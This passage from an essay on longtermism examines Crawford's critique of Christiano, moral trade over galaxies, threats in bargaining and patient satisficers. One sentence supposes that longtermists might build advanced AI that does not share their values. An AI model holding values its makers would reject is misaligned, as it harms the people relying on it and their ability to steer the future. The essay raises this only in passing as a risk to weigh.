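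Crawford's historical cases are less convincing. The Crusades, Nazism and Maoism show that fanatical movements can spread quickly when people are frightened and want a strong group identity. But Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years and China's Cultural Revolution ten, so neither shows that fanatics can sustain rapid growth. Crawford accepts that it is implausible that any fanatical group would always spread faster than the kind of longtermists Christiano describes.

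In another of Crawford's examples, longtermists with values like Christiano's start at 5% and always have a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. They take turns having a rate of 2 and have a rate of 0.8 the rest of the time. One fanatical group is always spreading faster than the longtermists, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92, so the longtermists eventually outnumber them all.

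A group's size is also an imperfect guide to its influence. Longtermists of the kind Christiano describes may reason better and find it easier to cooperate with others. Fanatics may be more willing to seize power by force, in which case even a small group could do great harm.

Crawford disputes the first premise, arguing that people can shape the distant future without caring about it, as when a politician designs institutions for personal advantage. People who do care may hesitate to take drastic action, because they know how much is at stake and how easily they could be wrong. This seriously weakens Christiano's argument about politics, but it weakens the argument about savings less, because a hesitant investor's money keeps growing.

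The third premise can fail even if longtermists like Christiano control everything, because they might build advanced AI that does not share their values, or give it values they would later have rejected. These possibilities affect whether the future will be good, but they do not show which movements will gain influence.

### Trading nearby galaxies for distant ones

Movements can also gain resources by trading with people who want different things. *Moral trade* describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving more to charities that fight poverty, and both think the world is better as a result.

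Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies the idea to space. Most people might get nearly everything they want from a pleasant life in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible, anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each side gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

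Suppose there are 1,000 other galaxies, and a satiable majority owns 90% of each galaxy, including the Milky Way. An insatiable minority owns the rest. For the majority, owning all of the Milky Way would be worth 99 points, and owning all the other galaxies would be worth 1 point in total. The minority gets one point for each galaxy it owns. The minority then trades its 10% of the Milky Way for all of the majority's holdings elsewhere.

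| | Majority's points | Minority's points | Minority's share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 90 | 100.1 | 10% |
| After the trade | 99 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The minority gains almost everything with the majority's consent. But it would also have gained slightly by trading its tenth of the Milky Way for just over a tenth of one other galaxy, so a majority that bargained hard could have kept nearly all its distant holdings and reached about 99.9 points. The majority has little reason to bargain hard, because less than one point depends on it. Differences in patience can lead to similar trades, in which people who want resources soon sell their claims on the distant future, like the buyers of 100-year leases.

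Such trades depend on the two sides wanting different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but pray to different gods. Each would gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other, because no act of worship serves both gods. Two insatiable movements that each want every galaxy for a different purpose are in the same position.

The satiable majority may also shrink. Very rich people who have satisfied their other wants may turn to something they can never have enough of, even something selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of people with insatiable values. The maximisers in the example could then end up with 99.9% of resources, with altruists controlling only about 1% of that share.

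Threats could put altruists at a disadvantage in bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Altruists may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own. Carrying out the threats would be worse still. If a unit of resources spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, spending 1% on harm outweighs the good done with the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

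A majority could also forbid the trade, or ban what the minority wants to create. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such prohibitions to bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who valued only pleasure might consider some of the best goods available. And if a few people held all the power, altruists might have nothing to offer in trade.

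After the trade in the example, the majority owns only 0.1% of all resources and depends on the minority to keep its word. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. No such contract exists yet, and without one the majority might be wise to keep more resources than it wants to use.

### Patience without altruism

Altruists differ widely in how patient they are. Trammell cites a survey of people in the effective altruism movement in which 377 answered a question about time preference. Of these, 44% gave later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, while 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more. Selection for saving would favour the more patient altruists. It would equally favour a family that wanted only richer descendants, provided each generation kept saving.

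A patient agent can be a satisficer too. Suppose a trust wants to maintain a village church forever, and the upkeep costs $1 million a year in today's money. At a real return of 5%, it needs $20 million. If it starts with $1 million and spends nothing, it reaches that in about 61 years. It then spends its whole return on the church and stops growing. If everyone else's real wealth grows by 3% a year, the trust's share of the total falls by about 3% a year. The trust can do everything its founder wanted for centuries while losing almost all its influence. A fund that wanted to maintain as many churches as possible would have a reason to go on saving.

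But an insatiable value does not make its holder patient. A charity that wants to save as many lives as it can this year will spend all its money by December, and next year will have only what new donors give.
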